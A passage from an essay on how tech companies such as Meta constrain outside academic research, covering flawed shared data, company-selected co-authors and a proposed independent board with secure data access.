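Outside co-authors could help. A tenured professor can refuse to sign a softened paper, or say publicly that a finished one was never released. But the professor needs to see the raw records, because a company can make mistakes in the data, or deliberately alter it, before handing it over. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data. After producing several papers, they learned that the data lacked nearly half of the users whose politics Meta had identified. Nothing suggests that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no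 second source to check against.

The company usually also chooses the outside researchers it works with. The two academics leading the election collaboration already had ties to Meta, they had to pick colleagues from an earlier Meta project, and Meta approved the designs. The project's appointed observer called it "independence by permission". An academic who depends on a company for the next dataset has some of the same reasons to be tactful as an employee. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that a tenth of the authors in their sample accounted for 79% of the years of industry funding and collaboration.

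An independent board could choose the outsiders instead and let them work on a secure computer from which they can't copy users' records. The European Union's Digital Services Act already allows a similar arrangement for research on large online platforms. The main drawbacks would be reduced privacy and the time the company would have to spend. Staff records would be the hardest to share, since an engineer who criticised the boss in a confidential interview with a colleague may not want a professor to read the transcript.
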